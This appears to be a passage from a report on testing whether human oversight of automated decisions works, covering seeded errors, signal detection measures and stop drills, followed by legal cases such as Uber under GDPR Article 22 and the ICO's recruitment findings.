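A seeded error has a known answer, so it measures the catch rate directly. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used this method, with one seeded error per person. Many airports use it continuously through threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a message then shows whether the threat was a projected one. A message also appears if the screener misses a projected threat.

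*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these projected threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. About 3% of bags contained one. To check whether screeners' scores reflected their ability to find real threats, the study compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who did better on the projected threats were also more likely to find the real ones. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

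However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. Some projected images are unrealistically easy to spot. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked artificial. A seeded test is therefore better for comparing supervisors, or following them over time, than for predicting exactly how many real errors they will catch.

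Scores at the airport also rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they had learned to recognise the pictures. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to distinguish the better ones from the rest. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

Seeds also test only the step where someone inserts them. In 2015, undercover testers got weapons and fake explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fortune, 2015). One tester set off a metal detector, and the officers who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Projected X-ray images could not have exposed this weakness in the pat-down. According to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, the inspector general told Congress that the auditors who ran the tests had no specialised background or training.

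Finally, someone has to use the test results. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported their screeners' test results as required. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also said they didn't systematically analyse the results for national trends. After GAO recommended complete reporting, TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

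### Choosing, hiding and withdrawing seeds

A hospital study shows how to run this kind of test during ordinary professional work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to a breast screening service's caseload over nine months. Fifty showed cancers, and 50 came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two more years. A radiologist on the research team chose tumours that varied in type and difficulty. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and matching records, and kept the results out of official reports. Participants who tried to file a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case beforehand.

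An organisation could adapt this procedure as follows.

1. **Choose cases with a known answer.** The system's own past errors are usually more realistic than invented ones. Errors that came to light may be the obvious ones, however, so someone should add subtler examples. The set also needs correct cases that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.
2. **Hide them.** Change the names and dates, and make sure that the details match in every database the supervisor might check. Spread the seeds across days, shifts and supervisors.
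3. **Block the consequences.** The software must stop any payment, letter or command that a seed could trigger, whatever the supervisor decides. Test this block on a dummy case first.
4. **Withdraw them.** Someone outside the team should hold the list of seeds and remove each one from the queue, the customer records and the performance statistics on the same day. If the seed was an alteration to a real case, the supervisor must then decide the original. Airport screeners likewise have to inspect the bag again without the projected threat.
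5. **Tell the supervisor the result.** Staff should know in advance that seeding happens, but not when. The radiologists in the hospital study had consented to take part.

Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can mislead screeners who meet threats only as projected images. Once these screeners learn that a bag contains no projected threat, they may assume it is safe. A supervisor in an office could similarly dismiss a strange case as "probably a test". Supervisors should treat every case as real until the software confirms that it is a test.

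### How many seeds are enough

Suppose an organisation wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its supervisors catch at least 90% of errors. If their true catch rate were exactly 90%, they would catch all of *n* seeds with probability 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 29 seeds, where it is 4.7%. A team that catches 29 out of 29 has therefore met the standard. If the organisation is willing to allow some misses, it needs more seeds:

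| Misses allowed | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

The organisation must choose a row before the test. If it starts with 29 seeds, sees a miss and then adds 17 more, it gives itself a second chance to pass by luck.

A small test also fails many good teams. Supervisors who catch 95% of errors have only a 23% chance of catching all 29 seeded errors, and a 41% chance of missing no more than two out of 61. One or two misses therefore don't prove that a team's catch rate is below 90%, but if the team catches only 20 of the 29, its rate is almost certainly below that.

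These numbers apply to a team as a whole, and only to errors like the seeds. Comparing individuals takes many more seeds. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed to see about 100 projected threats before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. When a score has consequences such as compulsory training, they advise a higher standard, which required 214 projected threats on average. A supervisor who handles 140 cases a day, with one seed in every hundred, would take about 14 weeks to see 100 seeds. Most organisations should therefore test the team and be cautious about ranking its members.

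Automated reviewers need testing too, and outside testers have begun to examine them, as METR did in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

### Skill and suspicion

A supervisor who rejected every output would catch every error, so a test of supervision should not rely on the catch rate alone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why people catch or miss errors. Sensitivity is how well they can distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error when they have some evidence of one.

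The standard measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A person who guesses has a *d′* of 0. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each see 1,000 cases, 30 of them wrong:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
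| False-alarm rate | 30% | 5% |
| *d′* | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| Errors caught (of 30) | 24 | 15 |
| Correct cases rejected (of 970) | 291 | 49 |

Ana catches more errors, but Ben is better at telling errors from correct cases. He misses half of the errors because he needs more evidence before he rejects a case. If he lowered his threshold until he caught 80% of errors, as Ana does, he would reject about 21% of correct cases, while she rejects 30%.

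They therefore need different help. Ben needs a reason to reject more, such as clearer instructions or less fear of being blamed for an override. Ana would benefit from examples of the system's typical errors or better access to the evidence. Telling her to be less suspicious would reduce her false alarms, but she would also catch fewer errors.

Ana catches nine more errors than Ben but rejects about 242 more correct cases, or about 27 for each extra error caught. For an organisation that must choose between them as they are now, Ana is the better choice if missing an error does more than 27 times as much harm as rejecting a correct case. That could easily be true of a dangerous prescription, but probably not of a typing error in an invoice.

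The comparison also shows how a training course can appear to work when it doesn't. If Ben took a course on automation bias and came back with Ana's rates, his catch rate would have risen from 50% to 80%, but his *d′* would have fallen. He would be more suspicious but no better at recognising errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount a system's output too much, though they add that erring in this direction may still be safer.

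*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of people who check AI-assisted work, and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. It also describes a correction for small samples, where a perfect score would make *d′* infinite. The tester adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number of seeds, so 29 out of 29 becomes 29.5 out of 30, or 98.3%. The same adjustment applies to false alarms.

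An organisation that looks only at overall accuracy can also miss a change in how much evidence people require before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI recommendation can cause such a change, and so alter which mistakes people make, while their performance stays the same.

The usual signal detection formula assumes that the evidence for correct and wrong cases follows two normal curves of equal width, which may not be true. The method also requires someone to know which cases are wrong. This is often possible for inaccurate outputs, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that an organisation must choose a standard of fairness before it can measure how well people detect unfair outputs.

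### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a system becomes harder to supervise as it improves. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

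Evans and colleagues found the same pattern among experts. In the hospital's normal work, where about 1% of mammograms showed cancer, including the seeded cases, radiologists missed 30% of the seeded cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The laboratory differed in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Poor motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the hospital, where they believed the patients were real.

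Researchers often explain this effect as a change in threshold, since people reasonably demand more evidence for something they rarely see. If so, false alarms should become rarer too. In the hospital study they fell from 27% to 20%, although that difference could be due to chance. Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

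How often a particular kind of error occurs affects whether a supervisor will notice it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor who regularly finds billing errors may still miss the one case a year in which the system mixes up two patients.

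This is also why seeding can inflate the result. Adding seeds makes errors more common, and people catch common errors more easily. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers mixed 50 extra images that contained a T, with feedback, into 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images. In a second experiment, students searched for two different letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how many of the extra images contained it. The researchers found little sign of any benefit for a letter that never appeared in the extra images.

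If an organisation seeds errors for a month, gets a good result and then stops, its supervisors may become less attentive than they were during the test. It is better to keep seeding at the same low rate, so that the test conditions become the normal conditions. The seeded errors also need to vary in kind and change over time, or supervisors will become good at finding only the familiar ones.

Permanent seeding may not make supervisors more skilled. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared inserted test cases with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. It found that the inserted cases changed people's threshold, but found no convincing evidence that they improved sensitivity. A change of threshold may still be enough for someone like Ben.

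### Blind second review

Seeds cover only the kinds of error someone has thought of. To look for others, an organisation can ask a second reviewer to judge a random sample of real cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the system's recommendation. The sample must include approved cases, unlike the second opinions in Utah's pilot, which covered only renewals the first physician had questioned. When the two reviewers disagree, a third person decides the case without knowing who gave which answer.

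Suppose a supervisor approves 970 of 1,000 proposals and rejects 30. Independent reviewers examine all 30 rejections and find that 10 were justified. They also examine 200 of the approvals and find that eight, or 4%, were wrong. At that rate, the supervisor missed about 39 errors among the 970 approvals and caught 10, so the catch rate is about 20%. Because this estimate relies on only eight errors found in the sample, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 37%. Even the top of that range would be a clear failure for most purposes.

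This method needs no invented cases, so none can leak into the real world. But the second reviewer may share the supervisor's blind spots, for example when both rely on the same incomplete patient file. For some of the sample, the second reviewer should therefore collect new information, perhaps by calling the patient.

Separating the judgements can also improve the decisions themselves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. An organisation might therefore keep blind review as the normal procedure for its most serious decisions, if it can afford the extra staff.

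### Outcomes with and without the supervisor

A supervisor can catch errors and still do more harm than good. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm that the human's interventions cause. By this standard, Ana and Ben may both be making outcomes worse. Without a supervisor, 30 of every 1,000 cases have the wrong outcome. If each rejection of a correct proposal also produces a wrong outcome, there are about 64 wrong outcomes with Ben supervising and 297 with Ana.

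Wrongly rejecting a case may cause only a short delay, while missing an error could injure someone, so an organisation has to weigh the outcomes by the harm they do. The example also shows the value of checking rejected cases again before anyone acts on them.

The most direct test is to assign cases at random, either to the system alone or to the system with a supervisor's review, and then check the outcomes in both groups. If the system is wrong 3% of the time and supervision halves that rate, the organisation would need about 1,500 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Random assignment is suitable only where errors do little harm and can be reversed, which rules out removing the doctor from half of a hospital's prescriptions.

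A safer version of the test keeps the supervisor in place. The software records what the system would have done, and the supervisor decides as usual. The outcomes can differ only where the supervisor changed something, so independent reviewers need to examine only those changes. If supervisors changed 100 proposals, correcting an error in 70 and introducing one in 30, the supervision prevented 40 more errors than it caused. This doesn't show how many errors the supervisors missed, and it can't detect indirect effects, such as a vendor's staff taking more care because they know somebody is checking.

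Gaube and colleagues describe an even more demanding goal, which is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. Testing this requires a third group of cases, which people decide without the system. If an organisation finds that its experts do best alone on unusual cases and the system does best alone on routine ones, it has evidence for giving the system a different permission level for each kind of case.

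### Stop drills

A supervisor who recognises a serious fault must also be able to stop the system in time. A stop drill measures how long this takes, so the organisation can compare it with the intervention window. The tester starts a harmless simulation of a fault in a safe copy of the system or on seeded cases, without warning the supervisor. An observer records when the fault begins, when someone notices it, when that person decides to stop the system, and when the system actually stops.

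Pressing the stop button may prevent new work while hundreds of queued emails continue to go out, or it may interrupt a transfer halfway and leave the accounts inconsistent. The tester therefore has to check that nothing is still running and that the system has reached a safe state.

Suppose the window is 10 minutes, and ten drills take 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 14 minutes. The supervisor was too late in one of the ten drills, even though the average was only 6.2 minutes. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. If a late stop would be catastrophic, the organisation needs many more drills, a longer window or an automatic limit.

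Announcing a drill beforehand removes the hardest part, which is noticing the fault. Drills can also miss faults that no single supervisor can see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases. A fault that affects one case per reviewer may never look serious to any individual reviewer, so some drills should test whether the person watching the totals notices it.

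### Checklists and experiments

All of this takes more work than completing a checklist, and organisations will want to know whether they need it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches under the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires, among other things, that people supervising high-risk systems can understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely.

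An auditor can use a checklist to test these requirements, such as whether supervisors have been adequately trained, have been warned about automation bias and have a stop button. Checklists are quick and familiar, but Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can satisfy one without reducing any risk. A complete list is also hard to write, because one could always add requirements about skills, shifts or workload.

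In an empirical test, supervisors monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Researchers can also compare different interfaces or working conditions. Such tests provide evidence of effectiveness, but they require expertise in studying people and money, which may be hardest for small companies to find. The results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test, or whether an update or a change of staff calls for a new one.

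Neither approach solves the problem of vague standards. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend its choice afterwards as the best possible. Some goals also lack a clear right answer, such as fairness, which has several definitions that nobody can satisfy all at once.

They suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when the checklist results are unclear. This would save money, but it would miss organisations whose checklists are clear, complete and misleading. It would be better if an organisation could fail on the checklist alone but never pass on it alone. For example, an organisation with no stop button would fail without an experiment, but one with a button would still need to run a drill to show that supervisors can use it.

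The amount of work that testing takes also varies. A controlled comparison of several interfaces may need a research team, but an office that already has a queue of cases and a file of past mistakes can prepare 29 seeds in a few days.

For certain systems that identify people, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that two people signed, but would need to plant some false matches to find out whether the second person really looked.

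### An audit of a claims office

The following audit is invented. An insurer uses an AI system that recommends refusing about 12,000 claims a month. Eight reviewers each handle about 75 of these recommendations a day, and can either confirm the refusal or pay the claim. The refusal letters go out at six each evening.

The auditor begins with the records, which look good. Reviewers override 3% of the recommendations, or 360 a month. The median decision takes 4 minutes and 40 seconds, and very few take less than a minute. The override rate is 3.1% in the first hour of the day and 2.9% in the last. Individual reviewers' rates range from 2.4% to 3.5%, which is no more variation than chance would produce. All the reviewers have completed a course on automation bias, and the system has a stop button.

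Next, the auditor prepares 60 wrong refusals from old claims that customers later won on appeal, and 60 correct refusals that look unusual. These 120 seeds make up about 1% of the reviewers' work over four weeks. The software holds back every letter and payment that a seed would trigger, and the auditor removes the seeds each evening.

| Where the error was visible | Seeds | Caught |
|---|---|---|
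| On the summary screen | 20 | 18 |
| In the policy wording, one click away | 20 | 7 |
| In the medical report, in a separate system | 20 | 2 |
| **Total** | **60** | **27** |

The catch rate is 45% (95% confidence interval about 32% to 58%), which clearly fails the 90% standard the office had set. Reviewers also changed three of the 60 correct refusals, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Together with the catch rate, this gives a *d′* of about 1.5. These overall figures don't show the main problem, which is that reviewers almost never find errors in the medical reports, although they are good at recognising those on the summary screen.

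This happened because reviewers opened the medical report in only 8% of cases, according to access logs. They usually skipped it because it meant logging in to another system. They spent most of the 4 minutes and 40 seconds writing a compulsory note for the file, so the office had mostly been measuring typing time. The notes usually reworded the system's own reasons.

The auditor then estimates how many wrong refusals get through. In a blind second review of 300 confirmed refusals, an experienced assessor with the full file disagrees with 11, and a third assessor decides that six of the 11 were wrong. That is 2%, or about 230 wrong refusals a month, although the true figure could be between about 90 and 500. Independent assessors also examine 100 of the reviewers' changes and find that 55 corrected a wrong refusal and 45 paid a claim that the policy didn't cover. The reviewers therefore correct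 about 200 wrong refusals a month and make about 160 mistaken payments.

These results are consistent with the seeded test, since the reviewers caught 200 of roughly 430 wrong refusals, or 46%. They also show that the supervision isn't entirely nominal, because without the reviewers nearly twice as many customers would wrongly lose their money.

For the stop drill, the auditor puts 40 seeded refusals from the same hospital, all with the same fault, into the queue at two in the afternoon. Each reviewer gets five of them. By six o'clock nobody has noticed a pattern, and no one has the job of watching for problems that would justify stopping the letters. When the auditor asks the duty manager to stop them, the stop button works, and the process takes four minutes.

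The insurer changes the software to display the relevant page of the medical report beside each recommendation, stops requiring reviewers to write a note, and sends a manager an hourly count of refusals by hospital. The auditor repeats the test with 61 new seeds and allows two misses. The reviewers catch 52, or 85%, which is much better but still fails. Seven of the nine misses involve medical reports, which the reviewers now see but don't always understand.

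The insurer therefore lowers the system's permission level for those claims. The system may summarise the medical report but may no longer recommend a refusal, and a nurse decides each claim from the full file. The reviewers continue to handle the other refusals under a weekly blind review until they pass a new test made up only of the kinds of claim they still handle.

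## Proving supervision to courts and regulators

A judge usually has only what the two sides submit, often years after the decision, whereas the insurer's auditor could plant test cases, read access logs and time the stop button. Organisations have therefore tended to offer descriptions of their procedures as evidence of human involvement. A Dutch court accepted such a description from Uber in 2021, but a higher court rejected it two years later.

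### What Article 22 prohibits

Both judgments concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. It generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose computer decides who gets a mortgage. A customer must be able to ask an employee to reconsider the decision.

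The prohibition doesn't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, so an organisation accused of breaking it has a strong reason to say that someone was. European regulators' guidelines limit this defence by requiring that the involvement be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

The effect on the person must also be serious enough. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly. It found that fines at Ola, another ride-hailing company, did. Ola's software fined drivers for rides it classified as invalid, and the company had to explain the main criteria behind those fines. The dispute over matching continues in a collective action by the foundation Stichting WIE International. In a summary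 of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software allocates rides and sets drivers' pay.

### Uber's two reviewers

Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, describes the kinds of fraud at issue, such as posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that its software only raised a signal, which a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

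The District Court accepted this and found meaningful human intervention. But Gellert and colleagues point out that Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's account. The court therefore didn't have to examine how well the team worked. Uber still lost part of the case. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the judgment, it had to show two of the four drivers the personal data behind its decisions because it had never specified what those drivers had done.

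A few weeks earlier, the same court had ruled in favour of six other drivers and found that Uber had dismissed them solely by automated means. Uber had not appeared in court. According to ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), the company said it had only just learned of the case because the drivers' lawyers had not followed proper procedure. The two judgments reached opposite conclusions about Uber's dismissals, but in each case one side had not challenged the other's account, so neither judgment is good evidence of what the reviewers did.

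On appeal, the drivers did challenge Uber's account. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It held that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated. Published accounts of the judgment identify four gaps in Uber's evidence:

- **The reviewers' competence.** TaxiPoint, a trade publication, quotes the court's finding that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge. They worked in Kraków.
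- **Their influence on the decision.** BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's analysis, reports that Uber did not explain how the human factor had affected the outcome.
- **Contact with the drivers.** The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.
- **Examples and numbers.** According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account.

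Uber had described a procedure but had not shown what happened when its employees followed it. Requiring a second reviewer adds little if neither reviewer reads the case. If two reviewers work independently and each would question 5% of wrong fraud signals, requiring both to agree stops just under 10% of them. If each would question half, it stops 75%. The second reviewer may add nothing if they can see that the first has agreed.

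The remaining driver lost on this point because he did not dispute that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court considered the interview enough to make actual human intervention plausible. An interview is useful evidence because the reviewer could learn something the software didn't have, but it doesn't show that the reviewer would have changed their mind. The court was deciding whether a person had taken part in one decision, which takes much less evidence than showing that the team reliably caught false accusations.

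The appeal judgment also entitles drivers subject to a solely automated decision to learn which factors Uber considered and, in general terms, how it weighted them. Uber could not withhold everything by calling it a trade secret. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions, because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person decides. The limit gives companies a second reason to claim that a person was involved, since they may not have to explain the algorithm if the claim succeeds.

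The drivers won their case but did not get their information promptly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

### Suspensions that nobody reviewed

A review before the final decision may also come too late. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022, in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings.

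Uber disagrees. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company says fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also said that few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated across Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final court decision yet.

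The AP treats a temporary suspension as a separate decision because the driver loses income from the moment it starts. Under that approach, Uber could have had excellent reviewers for permanent closures and still have broken the law when it temporarily suspended drivers. Other organisations could easily make the same mistake. A bank might freeze an account automatically while an analyst investigates, and describe the analyst as the person who decides, but the freeze is already a significant decision for a customer who can't pay the rent that week.

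The disagreement over permanent deactivations should be easier to settle. For each of the 126 drivers, a record made at the time could show who looked at the case, what they read and when the account closed, which a policy requiring human review could not.

### When a score decides the outcome

An organisation can also fall under Article 22 even if a person makes every final decision. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict how likely people are to repay their debts. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score, SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

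In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain the score, and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Dutch government told the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, in a letter that Article 22 can therefore apply even if a person takes the final decision.

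The ruling matters to any company that sells scores as "decision support". If customers nearly always follow the scores, the seller may be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The seller would then need to know how its customers use the scores.

The ruling doesn't set an exact limit on reliance. A lender that follows nearly all low scores may still have staff who examine each application. It could show this by recording which documents each employee opened and how often the employee's answer before seeing the score matched it.

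The Dutch authority has applied similar reasoning to software that selects citizens for checks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that public bodies may use such software without a specific law if they first examine the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case.

The law may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the proposal would replace an individual's right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. An organisation could meet these conditions even if a person could have made the decision.

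### Green candidates and red candidates

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes scoring people from their data.

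The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its March 2026 findings on more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools. A person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who just applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate is not meaningfully involved. Experts who chose the scoring criteria don't count either, because they did so long before anyone applied and couldn't influence a particular result.

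Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They told managers to review candidates' scores and choose by hand who went through to the next stage. The ICO concluded that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, and employers couldn't consistently show how they prevented this when there were many applications.

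In the ICO's case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of their answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

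Supervision can therefore be real for one candidate and nominal for another in the same afternoon. Suppose 400 people apply, and the tool labels 100 green and 300 red. Ten of the green candidates are unsuitable, and 30 of the red ones would have been good. The manager spends four minutes on each green application and four seconds on each red one:

| | Green | Red | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 300 | 400 |
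| Average time | 4 minutes | 4 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Tool's errors | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Errors the manager corrects | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 3% | 23% |

An auditor who checked only the shortlist would find a catch rate of 80%. Even the overall rate of 23% overstates how well red candidates are protected. The manager's behaviour is quite sensible from the employer's point of view. If there are twelve interview places and plenty of good green candidates, the employer loses very little by missing a good red one. Nearly all of the harm falls on the rejected candidate. More training is unlikely to change the manager's behaviour, because the manager has already had the right training.

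Similarly, in the Uber case, the driver who got an interview may have had real supervision, while the other three did not. Anyone testing supervision should therefore report results separately for each group that the system treats differently. In hiring, the most informative seeded error is a red label on a good candidate.

The ICO says employers can either arrange meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. Employers who apply the safeguards must tell candidates about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them access to human intervention. UK law now allows most significant automated decisions on these terms, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health information.

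In the example, reading all the red applications for four minutes each would take 20 hours. If the employer won't pay for that, openly automating the rejections may be better for candidates than pretending to review them. A rejected candidate would at least learn that software had made the decision and could ask a person to look again. But this works only if candidates ask for a review and someone with time and authority reads their requests. Otherwise, the appeal provides only nominal supervision.

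The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) gives more detailed guidance on the new provisions. The ICO issued it as a draft on 31 March 2026 and still listed it as under consultation in June. The ICO plans to withdraw the previous version once the new one is final, so an organisation should check which version is in force before relying on either.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

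Disputes under Article 22 are mostly about decisions already made. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to plan supervision before they use a high-risk system. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, pricing health insurance, and ending a working relationship. The last of these could cover software like Uber's.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly covers how the provider must design the system, and Article 26 adds the deployer's duties. The right-hand column of the table shows what an inspector could miss even when the paperwork is complete.

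| Provision | What it requires | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) and (2) | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | How many errors they catch, since the Act sets no minimum |
| 14(3) | Measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | Whether the deployer carries out the measures left to it |
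| 14(4)(a) | Supervisors can understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect faults | Whether they notice a fault on an ordinary shift |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness changes any of their decisions |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Whether they do so when the output is plausible but wrong |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether targets or fear of blame stop them |
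| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene, or stop the system safely | Whether they can do it in time |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control | Whether the second person looks |
| 26 | The deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Whether they have enough time for each case |

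The wording of Article 14(4) explains most of the gaps. The provider must supply the system so that supervisors "are enabled" to do these things. A provider can satisfy this with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, even if a customer's staff never use the button. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with workplace causes of automation bias, and they question whether requiring awareness of the bias is enough.

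Suppose a vendor's instructions tell employers to have a trained person read every application, and an employer gives one manager one day to read 400 of them. The vendor may have complied with Article 14, but the employer has probably breached Article 26. The employer's file would still contain a training certificate and a named supervisor, so an inspector would have to ask about the workload to find the problem.

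These duties don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The delay gives regulators and standards bodies time to specify what effective supervision means, and they could include tests of performance. Meanwhile, the GDPR already applies to many of the same decisions.

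### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green doubts that such rules protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require meaningful human involvement.

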